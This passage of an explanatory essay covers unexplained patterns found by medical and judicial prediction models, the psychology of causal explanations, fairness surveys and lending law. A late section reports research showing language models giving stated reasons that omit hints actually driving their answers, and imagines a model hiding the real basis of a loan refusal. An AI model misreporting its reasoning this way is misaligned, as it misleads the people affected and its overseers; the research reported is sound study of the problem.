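Their studies report results as an AUC ("area under the curve"), as do the 0.86 and 0.77 figures in the pneumonia project. Suppose a program scores photographs of eyes by how likely each is to show a woman's eye. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen woman gets a higher score than a randomly chosen man. If three women score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and three men score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the woman scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

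Accuracy, unlike AUC, depends on a threshold. If the program labels everyone who scores above 0.5 a woman, it gets four of the six people right (67%). With a threshold of 0.35, it gets five right (83%). An AUC of 0.97 therefore doesn't mean that 97% of the answers are correct.

### Sex from photographs of the retina

Doctors have examined the retina, the layer at the back of the eye, since the mid-1800s without learning to tell men's from women's. In 2018, Ryan Poplin and colleagues trained a network on nearly 1.8 million retinal images to predict risk factors for heart disease. As a side result, it predicted the patient's sex with an AUC of 0.97.

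*Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) repeated the task with software that requires no programming. The network had an AUC of 0.93 and an accuracy of 86.5% on photographs from UK Biobank, a large British health study. Its accuracy was 78.6% on 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. Most of the drop came from eyes with disease at the fovea, the small pit in the centre of the retina. The network classified 69.4% of these eyes correctly, compared with 85.4% of the others. Korot and colleagues suggest that the fovea matters to the prediction, though eyes with disease there may also differ in other ways.

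Eye doctors had many guesses about what the networks were using. In *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) mention the distance between landmarks in the eye, the thickness of the optic nerve and traces of mascara. They trained their own network, which was 82.9% accurate, and used it to test some of these ideas.

One idea was that the network detected a patchwork in women's retinas caused by the X chromosome. Most women have two X chromosomes, but each cell uses only one, so the retina is a mix of cells that use different copies. Women with Turner syndrome have only one X chromosome, so a network that relied on the patchwork should have classified them as male. The network classified 33 of 36 photographs from these women as female, so Dieck and colleagues rejected the idea.

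They also covered small parts of 120 photographs with grey squares and recorded how the network's answer changed. The area around the optic disc, where the blood vessels branch out, mattered strongly in 80% of the photographs, and the centre of the retina mattered in about half. The size and position of the disc and the fovea were much the same in both sexes. But after studying hundreds of photographs that the network had classified correctly with high scores, the researchers noticed that the angle between certain vessels tends to be narrower in women. Takehiro Yamashita and colleagues had already reached a similar conclusion, starting from what anatomists knew about the shape of the eye.

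If people could see this difference, they should have been able to learn the task. Dieck and colleagues built an online quiz that explained the vessel angles, gave people 50 practice photographs with feedback, and then tested them on 50 more. The 210 participants averaged 54%, significantly better than guessing, and the best scored around 70%. Ophthalmologists did no better than anyone else. After learning about the angles, people beat guessing by an average of 4 percentage points, compared with 33 for the network. Some of this gap may be because people are bad at judging angles by eye.

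A computer that measures the features does better. *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2024) uses 42 measurements of each of 1,653 healthy eyes from the Japanese island of Kumejima. Thirty-six describe colour at nine places on the retina, and the others describe the angles of vessels and the shape and position of the optic disc. A weighted sum of the measurements distinguishes men from women. Its reported accuracy of 80.4% is probably an AUC of 0.80, since the researchers used AUC to measure accuracy. On average, women had a more oval disc, vessels closer to the fovea and a greener colour around the disc.

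People can now describe part of the difference between men's and women's retinas, but they still don't know what produces it. When Yamashita and colleagues looked at men and women separately, eye length was only weakly related to how masculine the retina looked (correlations of 0.12 and 0.13, where 1 would be a perfect relationship), and body height was unrelated. Eye length had seemed a promising explanation because men have slightly longer eyes and the vessels shift as the eye gets longer.

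Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026), in *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, then looked for links between the index and health. Smokers had more masculine retinas, but only because 69.5% of the men smoked, compared with 15.1% of the women. The difference disappeared within each sex. Women with high blood pressure had more feminine retinas. The researchers had not expected this, because female hormones seem to protect against high blood pressure. The difference appeared only in women aged 50 or over, and the researchers suggest that high hormone levels had protected these women until menopause.

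This explanation could be true, but hormones would have explained the opposite result even more easily. The researchers call it hypothetical, and when they analysed all the factors together, only sex was significantly related to the appearance of the retina. They also accept that their measurements may not fully capture the differences between the sexes. (They compare their 80.4% with an "accuracy" of 97% for Poplin's network, although that figure is an AUC.)

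The useful features may also change with disease. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, studied 2,967 photographs of eyes damaged by diabetes. They matched the men and women for age, ethnicity, blood sugar and severity of disease, and their better network had an AUC of 0.75. Their saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a prediction, highlighted the centre of the retina in women and the optic disc and outer vessels in men. In healthy eyes, the maps had highlighted similar areas for both sexes.

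Delavari and colleagues therefore suggest that diabetes may damage the retina differently in men and women. Women might be more prone to swelling in the centre of the retina, and men to the advanced form of the disease, in which new vessels grow. They acknowledge that a saliency map shows where the important information is but not what it is. Other researchers could still test the prediction by following patients over time, without understanding the network.

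### Race from X-rays and scans

Radiologists widely believe that they can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray. For *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained standard networks to predict patients' self-reported race. For chest X-rays the AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99, even on images from hospitals that weren't in the training data. The AUC was 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

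The researchers first suspected ordinary differences between the groups, such as body weight or how common certain diseases were. To test this, they tried to predict race from that information alone, without the images:

| Information used to predict race | AUC |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Diagnoses (two datasets) | 0.57 and 0.61 |
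| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together | 0.65 |

Bone density was another possible explanation, because some studies have found it to be higher in Black patients. Gichoya and colleagues removed the brightest parts of the chest X-rays, where bone shows up, and the AUC stayed at 0.94 or higher. They admit that some bone may have remained visible.

Then they damaged the images. One filter left only broad shapes, and another left only fine texture. The networks still predicted race well after heavy filtering of either kind, even from some texture images so degraded that radiologists couldn't tell they were X-rays. Adding noise reduced the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring reduced it to between 0.64 and 0.72. Even on images of 4 by 4 pixels, the networks did better than chance. No single part of the image was essential, and in most cases one ninth of it worked almost as well as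 the whole.

These experiments make several simple explanations unlikely, but they don't fully support the claim in the study's summary that the networks don't depend on proxies. Body-mass index is a single number, while a chest X-ray shows much more about a person's build, so a network could learn from details that the index doesn't capture. Gichoya and colleagues concede that a combination of such features could be partly responsible. When they trained a network on data with an equal distribution of diseases, its AUC was only 0.75. The smaller training set might explain this result, but differences in disease might also matter more than the table suggests.

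The information might also come from how hospitals take the images. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026), which presents a method for detecting such effects, cites a case where the identity of the scanner predicted with perfect accuracy which images had been labelled as hip fractures. If hospitals with different scanners also serve different racial groups, a network could predict race by recognising the scanner. Gichoya and colleagues tested this by training networks on images from a single machine or a single hospital, and the networks still predicted race well.

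That makes the choice of machine an unlikely explanation, but staff might position patients differently or change its settings. Gichoya and colleagues write that in two of the datasets, all patients had their images taken by the same processes, "presumably independently of race". Someone could check this assumption by recording the settings and comparing only patients whose images were taken the same way.

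Whatever the source of the information about race, a network trained to detect disease might use it without anyone noticing. Gichoya and colleagues tested for this by replacing the last layer of such a network and training the new layer to predict race. The new layer could do so, which means the rest of the network must have contained information about race. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) points out that the network could contain this information without using it to detect disease.

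Suppose a network reduces every X-ray to two numbers, a and b, which are unrelated and vary equally widely. If a + b indicates disease and a − b indicates race, the network needs both numbers to detect disease, and a new last layer could predict race from the same two numbers. But the sum and the difference are uncorrelated, so the disease score would not tend to be higher for one race than another.

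Glocker and colleagues also warn against attributing every difference in error rates to race. In one of their datasets, Black patients were on average five to eight years younger than the others and had fluid around the lungs less often. When Glocker and colleagues resampled the test data to correct for such differences, some of the gaps in error rates between groups disappeared.

A more direct test is to change what a network might be using. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023) did this with age. In the original data, patients with fluid around the lungs were about three years older on average than those without it. The researchers removed patients from the training data until the gap was 11.2 years, and networks trained on the altered data encoded age more strongly. *RoentMod* (2026) describes a program that edits X-rays instead. When its developers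 added one disease to a healthy image, existing networks also gave higher probabilities for other diseases.

Both tests require researchers to have some idea of what to change. They could vary the proportion of Black patients among the sick to see whether a network relied on race, but this wouldn't tell them how it recognised race. In 2023, Glocker and colleagues wrote that the exact mechanism was still unknown.

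### Diet from X-rays of the knee

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) chose tasks that they thought should be impossible. They trained networks on X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study of knee disease, to predict which patients avoided refried beans or beer. The AUC was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer, according to a passage from their paper quoted by Medical Independent (2025).

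Their explanation is that the networks recognised where, when and how each X-ray was taken. Hospitals use different equipment and put different markers on their images, and Healthcare in Europe reports that a network could even learn to predict the year of an X-ray. To see how this could help predict what people eat, suppose two hospitals each X-ray 1,000 people, of whom 700 avoid refried beans at the first and 400 at the second. A program that recognised only the hospital would achieve an AUC of 0.65, slightly better than the real network, but would do no better than guessing among patients at the same hospital.

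This explanation fits the result for beans better than the result for beer. Men and women may differ in how often they drink beer, and their knees differ in size, so some of the information about beer drinking could come from the knee itself. Hill has said that the problem "goes beyond bias from clues of race or gender", which suggests that he doesn't rule out such clues.

It is also unclear how much the equipment and markers contribute. When the researchers tried to remove such cues, the predictions got only slightly worse. The same information may well be present in many parts of an image, so a network could use what remains. A complete explanation would still need to show which cues the network uses.

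People are unlikely to believe that beans change the shape of a knee, so they look for a fault in the data. They might not look for one if the result sounded medically plausible. Hill told Ocean State Media in *Dartmouth study shows AI could be double edged sword in medical research* that people presume such associations must come from the patient's physiology. The AUC doesn't help them decide whether an association is physiological, since the 0.73 for beer is about as high as the 0.75 for predicting sex from diabetic eyes.

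Delavari and colleagues' saliency maps are weak evidence that diabetes affects men and women differently, because some parts of an image will affect any network's answer more than others. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* (2026) notes that the network for refried beans came with saliency maps too, and calls them spurious. Delavari and colleagues' maps are even weaker evidence because the researchers don't mention matching the patients by clinic or camera.

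The evidence for a real difference in healthy retinas is stronger. Korot and colleagues' network worked on images from another hospital and another model of camera, and Yamashita and colleagues measured differences without a deep network. Many studies of the knee lack such checks. *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression* (2026) reviewed 33 studies that used networks to predict how the disease would develop. 97% of them trained their networks on the Osteoarthritis Initiative's images, and only 27% tested them on data from elsewhere.

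### Judges' decisions from defendants' photographs

In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) trained a neural network to predict from a defendant's mug shot whether a judge in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, would jail the defendant until trial. The network does not predict whether the defendant will commit a crime.

The photograph alone gave an AUC of 0.625. With the charge, criminal record, age and sex as well, the AUC was 0.780. By this measure, the photograph contains 44.6% of the information that helps predict the decision:

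(0.625 − 0.5) / (0.780 − 0.5) = 44.6%

Judges jailed 23.3% of defendants. The quarter of defendants with the highest predictions based on their photographs were 20.4 percentage points more likely to go to jail than the quarter with the lowest. The difference between people arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes was only 4.8 points.

Ludwig and Mullainathan first checked whether familiar factors explained the network's predictions. They controlled for age, sex, race and skin tone, and for how attractive, competent, dominant and trustworthy people thought the defendants looked. They also paid people to guess which of two defendants a judge had jailed, in case people could recognise something they couldn't name. The guesses were right 51.4% of the time. After they accounted for all of this, the network's prediction was nearly as strongly related to the judges' decisions as before.

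To find out what else it was using, they developed a procedure that combines a second program with human observers:

1. The second program learns to generate realistic faces.
2. It alters a face step by step so that the first network predicts a higher or lower chance of jail, while keeping the face realistic.
3. People see pairs of altered faces and guess which has the higher prediction. They receive feedback and are paid for correct answers.
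4. They describe the difference in their own words.
5. Other people rate real photographs for the feature that was named most often, and the researchers check whether the ratings are related to the network's predictions and the judges' decisions.
6. The program makes new pairs that don't differ in this feature, and people look for another.

At first the participants did only slightly better than chance, but they soon reached nearly 70% accuracy. Many independently named the same feature, which the researchers call "well-groomed". In the second round, people noticed wider, rounder or puffier faces, which the researchers call "heavy-faced". Judges were more likely to release defendants with either feature. The difference in detention rates between the top and bottom quarters was 5.5 percentage points for grooming and 7 points for heavy faces. People who worked for public defenders and a legal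 aid society had not known about either pattern.

Ludwig and Mullainathan didn't name the features themselves because they might have seen whatever they expected to see. Agreement among strangers is better evidence, and the ratings of real photographs provide a separate check. If people had only imagined the difference, the ratings would probably have been unrelated to the network's predictions.

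The judges might still have been responding to something else that goes along with these features. Ludwig and Mullainathan found no sign that the features stood in for drug use, mental illness or poverty. They also ran an experiment in which people who were not judges made hypothetical decisions about whether to jail defendants. They randomly altered the defendants' faces to look more or less well-groomed or heavy-faced, and participants were more likely to jail those made to look less well-groomed or less heavy-faced. Appearance therefore affected the participants' decisions, but Ludwig and Mullainathan don't claim to have shown that it affects real judges.

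Another possibility is that judges correctly see a sign of risk in a defendant's face. Ludwig and Mullainathan calculate that for this to fully explain the pattern, the relationship between the network's prediction and rearrest would have to be almost twice as strong as it was among released defendants. Jailed defendants could raise the average that much only if the relationship were nearly five times as strong for them as for those released. They think this is implausible and tentatively conclude that judges are making a mistake.

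### How much the named features recover

Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes a way to measure how much of a predictable pattern a simpler model captures. Drew Fudenberg and colleagues call it completeness:

completeness = (baseline error − model's error) / (baseline error − lowest possible error)

The baseline is a naive prediction. A model that does no better has a completeness of 0, and a model that predicts as well as the available information allows has a completeness of 1. Since nobody usually knows the lowest possible error, researchers can use a flexible program such as a neural network to estimate it. Replacing errors with AUCs gives a rough comparison of the four cases:

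| Pattern | Network's AUC | Features that people have named or measured | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex from retinas | 0.97 | 42 measurements of colour, vessels and optic disc (AUC about 0.80) | about 65% |
| Race from chest X-rays | about 0.98 | Age, sex, diagnoses and body build (AUC 0.65) | about 31% |
| Avoiding beer from knee X-rays | 0.73 | Equipment, hospital markers and year | not measured |
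| Detention from photographs | 0.625 | Grooming and heavy faces | larger than known features other than sex, but no comparable AUC |

The figure for retinas comes from different groups of people, and the Kumejima researchers excluded diseased eyes and unclear photographs. Comparing their result with Korot and colleagues' AUC of 0.93 instead raises the share to 71%. The share also depends on the measure. In the judges' data, the already known demographic and psychological features have an AUC of 0.586, which is 69% of what the photograph achieves. But with R², the proportion of the variation in decisions that a prediction accounts for, the share is 49%.

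Even a high share doesn't prove that the network uses the named features, since two models can predict equally well using different features. Adding the network's prediction to the named features more than doubles R², from 0.0162 to 0.0370. The network must therefore be using a good deal of information that those features don't include, even though the features predict fairly well on their own.

People learned much more from the altered faces than from ordinary photographs. Those who practised on real pairs of defendants were right 51.4% of the time, compared with nearly 70% for those who saw altered pairs. The second group had a different task, guessing the network's prediction rather than the judge's decision, and the program had exaggerated the difference between the faces. But altered pairs differ mainly in the features that affect the network's prediction, whereas two real faces also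 differ in many irrelevant ways. The people who took the retina quiz saw only real photographs, and altered ones might have shown them more than the angles between vessels.

The same procedure would probably be less useful for explaining how networks predict race from X-rays. People can only name differences they can see, and the networks could predict race even from images that radiologists couldn't recognise as X-rays. Researchers may have to find the explanation by changing how the images are taken, or by measuring tissue properties that people can't see.

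Naming a feature also doesn't explain why it matters. Most people can suggest why a judge might be lenient with a tidy defendant, but few would have guessed that a heavier face helps too. One possible explanation is that round faces look harmless, but as with the employees' browsers, people could have explained the opposite result just as easily. To test this explanation, researchers could ask people to rate how threatening the altered faces look, then check whether heavier faces still receive more lenient decisions than other faces rated equally threatening.

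## Why people want a causal story

People who hear that judges are lenient towards round faces can quickly guess that such faces look harmless, and the finding then seems less strange. Psychologists have studied this habit of supplying causes since at least the 1970s. They found that causal stories affect which numbers people use, how well they think they understand things, and which decisions they consider fair.

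### Cabs, exams and eye colour

Tversky and Kahneman (1977), in *Causal Schemata in Judgments Under Uncertainty*, asked people how likely it was that the cab in a night-time hit-and-run accident was Blue. In the city, 85% of the cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness says the cab was Blue, and tests show that he gets the colour right 80% of the time in such light.

In 100 such accidents, with cabs in those proportions, the witness would correctly call 12 of the 15 Blue cabs Blue, but he would also call 17 of the 85 Green cabs Blue. So when he says "Blue", he is right in 12 of 29 cases, or 41%. Several hundred people answered versions of this question, and the most common answer was 80%, as if the proportions of cabs didn't matter.

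The researchers then changed one sentence for another group, saying that the two companies were about the same size but that Green cabs were involved in 85% of the city's cab accidents. The arithmetic is the same, yet the median answer fell to 55%. In a direct comparison of the two versions, the share of people who repeated the witness's 80% fell from 45% to 18%. Tversky and Kahneman think this is because a high accident rate suggests reckless drivers, which gives people a reason to suspect any particular Green cab, whereas the number of Green cabs on the road does not.

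When the researchers left out the witness, nearly everyone answered 15%. That answer relies on the number of cabs, which matters only if Green and Blue drivers have accidents equally often. The question doesn't say that they do, but people were willing to assume it. They ignored the number only when they had a witness to rely on, so the missing accident rates were probably not their reason for ignoring it.

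Icek Ajzen found a similar effect with exams. Participants read a short description of a student and estimated the chance that the student had passed. Some were told that about 75% of the class had passed and others that about 75% had failed, and the two groups' estimates differed by 34 percentage points. The difference was only 12 points when participants were told instead that a researcher had deliberately picked a sample in which about 75% had passed or failed. A high pass rate in a class suggests an easy exam, which helps explain why a student passed, whereas the researcher's choice of students doesn't explain anyone's result.

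People also trust a prediction more if it runs from cause to effect. Tversky and Kahneman asked 175 people which is more probable: that a girl has blue eyes if her mother does, or that a mother has blue eyes if her daughter does. Blue eyes are about equally common in both generations, so the two are equally probable. Only 35 people said so, while 106 chose the prediction from mother to daughter.

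This may be part of why the Monday row seems so weak to Mara. If people file on a Monday because other lenders have just refused them, filing on that day is a symptom of money trouble. A symptom can predict default as well as a cause can, but people tend to give it less weight.

### Adding a cause to the same numbers

A causal story can also improve people's reasoning. Tevye Krynski and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed in 2007 that people handle probabilities well when they can fit each number into a picture of what causes what. In *When does information about causal structure improve statistical reasoning?*, McNair and Feeney (2014) describe a test of this idea that used a question about breast cancer screening. Participants read that 1% of women have cancer and that 80% of those women get a positive mammogram. Some also read that 15% of women without cancer get a positive result. Others instead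 read that 30% of women have a benign cyst, which causes a false positive in half of them.

Out of 1,000 women, about 8 would have cancer and test positive, and about 150 would test positive without having cancer, so the chance of cancer after a positive result is about 5% in both versions. Roughly 45% of participants who read about the cysts got this right, compared with roughly 15% of those who didn't. Under 10% of those who read about the cysts ignored how rare cancer is, compared with about 30% of those who didn't.

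McNair and Feeney noticed that the people who read about cysts had also received an extra number, which might have helped them. In three experiments, they kept the numbers the same and varied only whether the false alarms had a stated cause. In one experiment, 64 people answered while also doing a second task. Knowing the cause didn't lead to more correct answers, though there was some evidence that it made people less likely to ignore the base rate (the share of all cases that have the condition). In the other two experiments, which had no second task, knowing the cause did help, but fewer people answered correctly than in the 2007 study. McNair and Feeney suggest that some populations may be better at such problems than others. Steven Sloman has reported that he couldn't reproduce the original effect with one of Tversky and Kahneman's problems. The effect is probably real, but smaller and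 less dependable than it first appeared.

### Zips, can openers and missed payments

People often know less of the causal story than they think. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed this in 2002 with everyday objects. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood the workings of 48 items, including zips and can openers. They then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. They rated their understanding lower after trying to explain than before. People overrated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, facts such as capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

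One possible reason is that people confuse knowing how to use something with knowing what happens inside it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker who asks, "How does this work?" That person wants instructions, not an explanation of radio waves. Someone who can operate the speaker may therefore feel that they know how it works.

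The same could be true of the rows in the lender's table that seem to make sense. Mara thinks she knows why missed payments predict default. If she had to write out the steps, she might find she couldn't say whether the usual cause is forgetfulness, illness, low pay or a willingness to take risks, or how much each contributes. The Monday row would still be more puzzling, but she might realise she understands the other rows less well than she thought.

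However, Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that people also lower their ratings of their own understanding after trying to explain something unrelated. A lower rating therefore doesn't always reveal a specific gap, and part of the fall may be a general loss of confidence.

Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, argues that scientific explanations are always incomplete, because most things have many causes that work only under certain conditions. He therefore thinks an incomplete explanation need not be an illusion, as long as scientists treat it as provisional. One tool he recommends is preregistration, in which researchers record their predictions and plans before they collect the data. The lender would do much the same by asking its loan officers about Mondays before showing them the default rates.

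### Which facts people let companies use

If people rely more on statistics that seem causal, they might also object when a company uses one that doesn't. In *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?*, Kiviat (2021) surveyed a representative sample of 1,095 American adults. They rated how fair it would be for a car insurer, and for a lender, to use each of 16 kinds of information to set prices or turn people away. Kiviat told them that the companies' own statistics had shown each kind to be predictive.

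This assurance didn't settle the matter for most people. While 75% thought it fair for a car insurer to use speeding tickets, only 33% thought it fair for a lender. Credit reports were acceptable to 68% for loans but to 36% for car insurance. About three-quarters thought it unfair for an insurer to look at what people buy at the grocery store. Opinion was almost evenly split on whether a lender should consider how many addresses a person has had in the past five years (36% fair, 37% unfair).

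Kiviat also asked people to explain some of their ratings. Those who thought a use was fair mostly said that the information was relevant. A few referred to the statistics, but far more described a connection that made sense to them, which she calls logical relatedness. Some reasoned from one situation to a similar one, saying for example that people who don't pay their television bill may not repay a loan either. Others reasoned from behaviour to character, like the respondent who wrote that people who are responsible with credit are more likely to be responsible drivers.

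Inferences about character can link almost any two facts, and they are easy to get wrong. One respondent defended counting addresses by saying that people who don't move a lot are more likely to repay. But among people in their first few years at an address, the scorecard Taylor described gave the most points to those who had just moved, so on that lender's figures the respondent's reason was wrong for at least those years.

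Having a story wasn't enough to make people accept a predictor, either. Most people can imagine why driving late at night might lead to accidents, but only about 30% thought an insurer should use the time of day. Their main objection was that it treats very different people alike. "A person might have to work 3rd shift or be a drug dealer," one of them wrote. Respondents made the same complaint about counting addresses, since people move because of an eviction but also for a better job. (The credit bureau data on moves within and between cities suggest that this distinction matters for risk as well as for fairness.)

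In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Redmiles and colleagues (2018) asked a similar question about criminal justice. They surveyed 576 people about a program that helps judges decide on bail, using facts such as a defendant's criminal history or the criminal records of friends and family. Participants judged these facts on eight properties, including whether each was relevant, reliable, chosen by the defendant and a cause of reoffending. The researchers could predict from a person's answers, with more than 85% accuracy, whether that person would call the use of a fact fair. Because the survey asked about relevance and causation separately, people could call a fact relevant without believing that it causes reoffending.

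Neither survey shows that a causal story makes people accept a predictor. People who already dislike the use of friends' criminal records may call the records irrelevant because of that dislike. A better test would randomly assign people to two groups, describe the same predictor to both, give only one group a causal explanation, and compare how acceptable each group rates the predictor.

Companies already act as if an explanation helps them win approval for a predictor. Kiviat describes an earlier debate about whether car insurers should use credit scores. When statistics alone failed to convince policymakers, people from the industry repeatedly told them that a credit score was a sign of personal responsibility. A company that needs approval therefore has a reason to look for a story that people will like, even if it hasn't tested that story.

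### Wolves in the snow

Untested stories can feel very convincing. Selbst and Barocas warn that intuition encourages people to make up "just so" stories, which seem coherent but are unreliable. They disagreed from memory about the program that used snow to tell wolves from huskies, and that case is a better example of the problem than they say.

Marco Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs they had picked so that all the wolves had snow behind them and none of the huskies did. They wanted a bad classifier, to see whether people would notice the fault. It linked snow with wolves because of the researchers' choice of photographs, not because of the wolves' habitat. If they had picked photographs with snow behind only the huskies, the classifier would have learned the opposite rule, and people could have explained it by saying that huskies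 pull sledges.

Ribeiro and colleagues showed the program's answers on ten photographs to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, and ten of them trusted it. The researchers then used LIME, the method described earlier, to show which parts of each image had mattered, and only three students still trusted it. The number who mentioned snow as something the program might be using rose from 12 to 25. Knowing that snow isn't part of a wolf was enough for the students to see the problem, even without a story about where wolves live.

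Stories do more harm when they protect a mistaken belief. Tversky and Kahneman gave people a description of an imaginary student, Tom W., then told them he had chosen an unexpected career. People easily explained his choice and hardly changed their picture of him. The researchers suspected that they would have explained any other surprise just as easily. If people can fit every new fact into a story with a small adjustment, no fact will persuade them to give it up. A loan officer who believes that Monday borrowers are disorganised could explain a year of repaid Monday loans by saying that the borrowers had learned their lesson.

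### Human deciders and accurate machines

People may ask for fewer explanations from humans than from algorithms because they think they already know how other people make decisions. In *The Human Black-Box*, Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) adapted Rozenblit and Keil's method and found that people overrate their understanding of human decision-making more than their understanding of algorithmic decision-making. They argue that people project their own way of deciding onto other humans more than onto machines.

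The public defenders' staff in Mecklenburg County, for example, presumably thought they had a fair idea of how judges decide, but they hadn't known about grooming and heavy faces.

Even the person who makes a choice may not know what influenced it. In an experiment described in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), people compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and said which was best. Forty percent chose the pair on the far right and 12 percent the pair on the far left. When the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have had any effect.

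People want explanations from machines. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people. Participants preferred systems whose decisions people can understand, and cared about this more when the stakes were high or the system distributed something scarce. But when they had to choose between an interpretable system and a more accurate one, they prioritized accuracy, even under those conditions.

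This suggests that many people would give up an explanation to get fewer mistakes. It doesn't show that they would be content with the Monday row. Participants were weighing whether people can understand how a system decides, and Mara already understands that. Survey participants can also take the stated accuracy for granted, while a hospital or lender has to ask whether it will last. The pneumonia networks were the most accurate models in their project, but relying on them could still have sent patients with asthma home.

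### The reasons that language models give

A language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, can give reasons as fluently as a person. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another computed its last digit, 5, and together they produced 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, but the researchers found no sign that the network had used that method.

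Other researchers have tested stated reasons by introducing a known influence and checking whether it appears in the explanation. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models several worked multiple-choice questions as examples, with the options rearranged so that the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, even where it was wrong. In this and a similar test, accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The written reasoning supported the wrong answers with arguments about the question and hardly ever mentioned the pattern. Similarly, people in the stockings study responded to position but gave other reasons for their choices.

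In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in models that write out long reasoning before they answer:

1. They asked a model a multiple-choice question and recorded its answer.
2. They asked it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is (A).
3. They kept the cases where the model had switched to the hinted answer, which shows that the hint probably made the difference.
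4. They counted how often the written reasoning acknowledged the hint.

When a hint influenced its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. For more troubling hints, such as a note that someone had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the figures were 20% and 29%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so the omissions weren't simply due to brevity.

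Planted hints are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of ordinary questions. For example, the researchers asked a model whether one thing is larger than another and, separately, whether the second is larger than the first. A yes to both must be wrong in one case, yet some models repeatedly answered yes to both and argued coherently for each answer. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

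The contrast with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 25% is smaller than it looks, because Chen and colleagues counted only cases where a hint had changed the answer, while Arcuschin and colleagues counted all pairs of questions and could catch a hidden influence only if it led to a contradiction. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that when a model had to work through a complicated hint to use it, the written reasoning nearly always showed this. Written reasoning therefore seems to be a better record of difficult steps than of simple cues. These tests all used models from 2025 or earlier, and the rates may be quite different for newer ones.

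Suppose Mara's lender asked a language model to decide on her loan application and explain the decision. The model might refuse her because she applied on a Monday, but write that a missed payment and a large loan suggest a strained budget. Both facts would be true, and Kiviat's respondents would probably have found them relevant. To find out whether they were the reason for the refusal, the lender would have to submit the same application many times, changing only the day.

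### Whether good stories are a good guide

Some of the demand for explanations may have little to do with causes. Selbst and Barocas cite research by Tom Tyler and others, who found that people care a lot about being treated with respect during a procedure, and may accept an unfavourable result if they are. Mara might be satisfied after talking to a courteous loan officer, even one who knows no more than she does about why Mondays matter. Or she might only want to know how to get the loan, and then "file on a Tuesday" is a complete answer. But if she wants to judge whether the rule is sound, she needs to know why the pattern exists.

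Wanting a story for that purpose is reasonable only if relationships with good stories are more trustworthy than others. None of these experiments measured this. They recorded which numbers people used, how much they thought they understood and what they considered fair, but not whether the predictors people found sensible kept working longer than others.

A lender could test whether relationships that people can explain last longer than ones they can't. Suppose it has 200 features that predict default. Before its loan officers see the results, it asks them whether each feature should raise or lower the risk of default, and why. For 100 features, most officers give the right direction and similar reasons. For the other 100, they split evenly on the direction. Five years later, the lender checks which features in each group still predict default.

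If 90 features in the first group and 60 in the second had lasted, people would have a reason to prefer features that come with a good story. Even so, a lender that had dropped every unexplained feature would have lost 60 good predictors to avoid 40 bad ones. If 75 in each group had lasted, the officers' stories would not have helped the lender decide which relationships to trust.

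## What the law requires to be explained

American lenders have had to give rejected applicants reasons since the 1970s, and American insurers often have to justify their pricing rules to a regulator. European law gives people a right to an explanation of many automated decisions.

Selbst and Barocas conclude that American credit law and European data protection law deal almost entirely with inscrutability. If they are right, Mara's lender could comply with both laws without finding out why its Monday loans go bad. That depends on whether each law requires a company to explain the outcome, the rule or the pattern.

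### Reasons for refusing a loan

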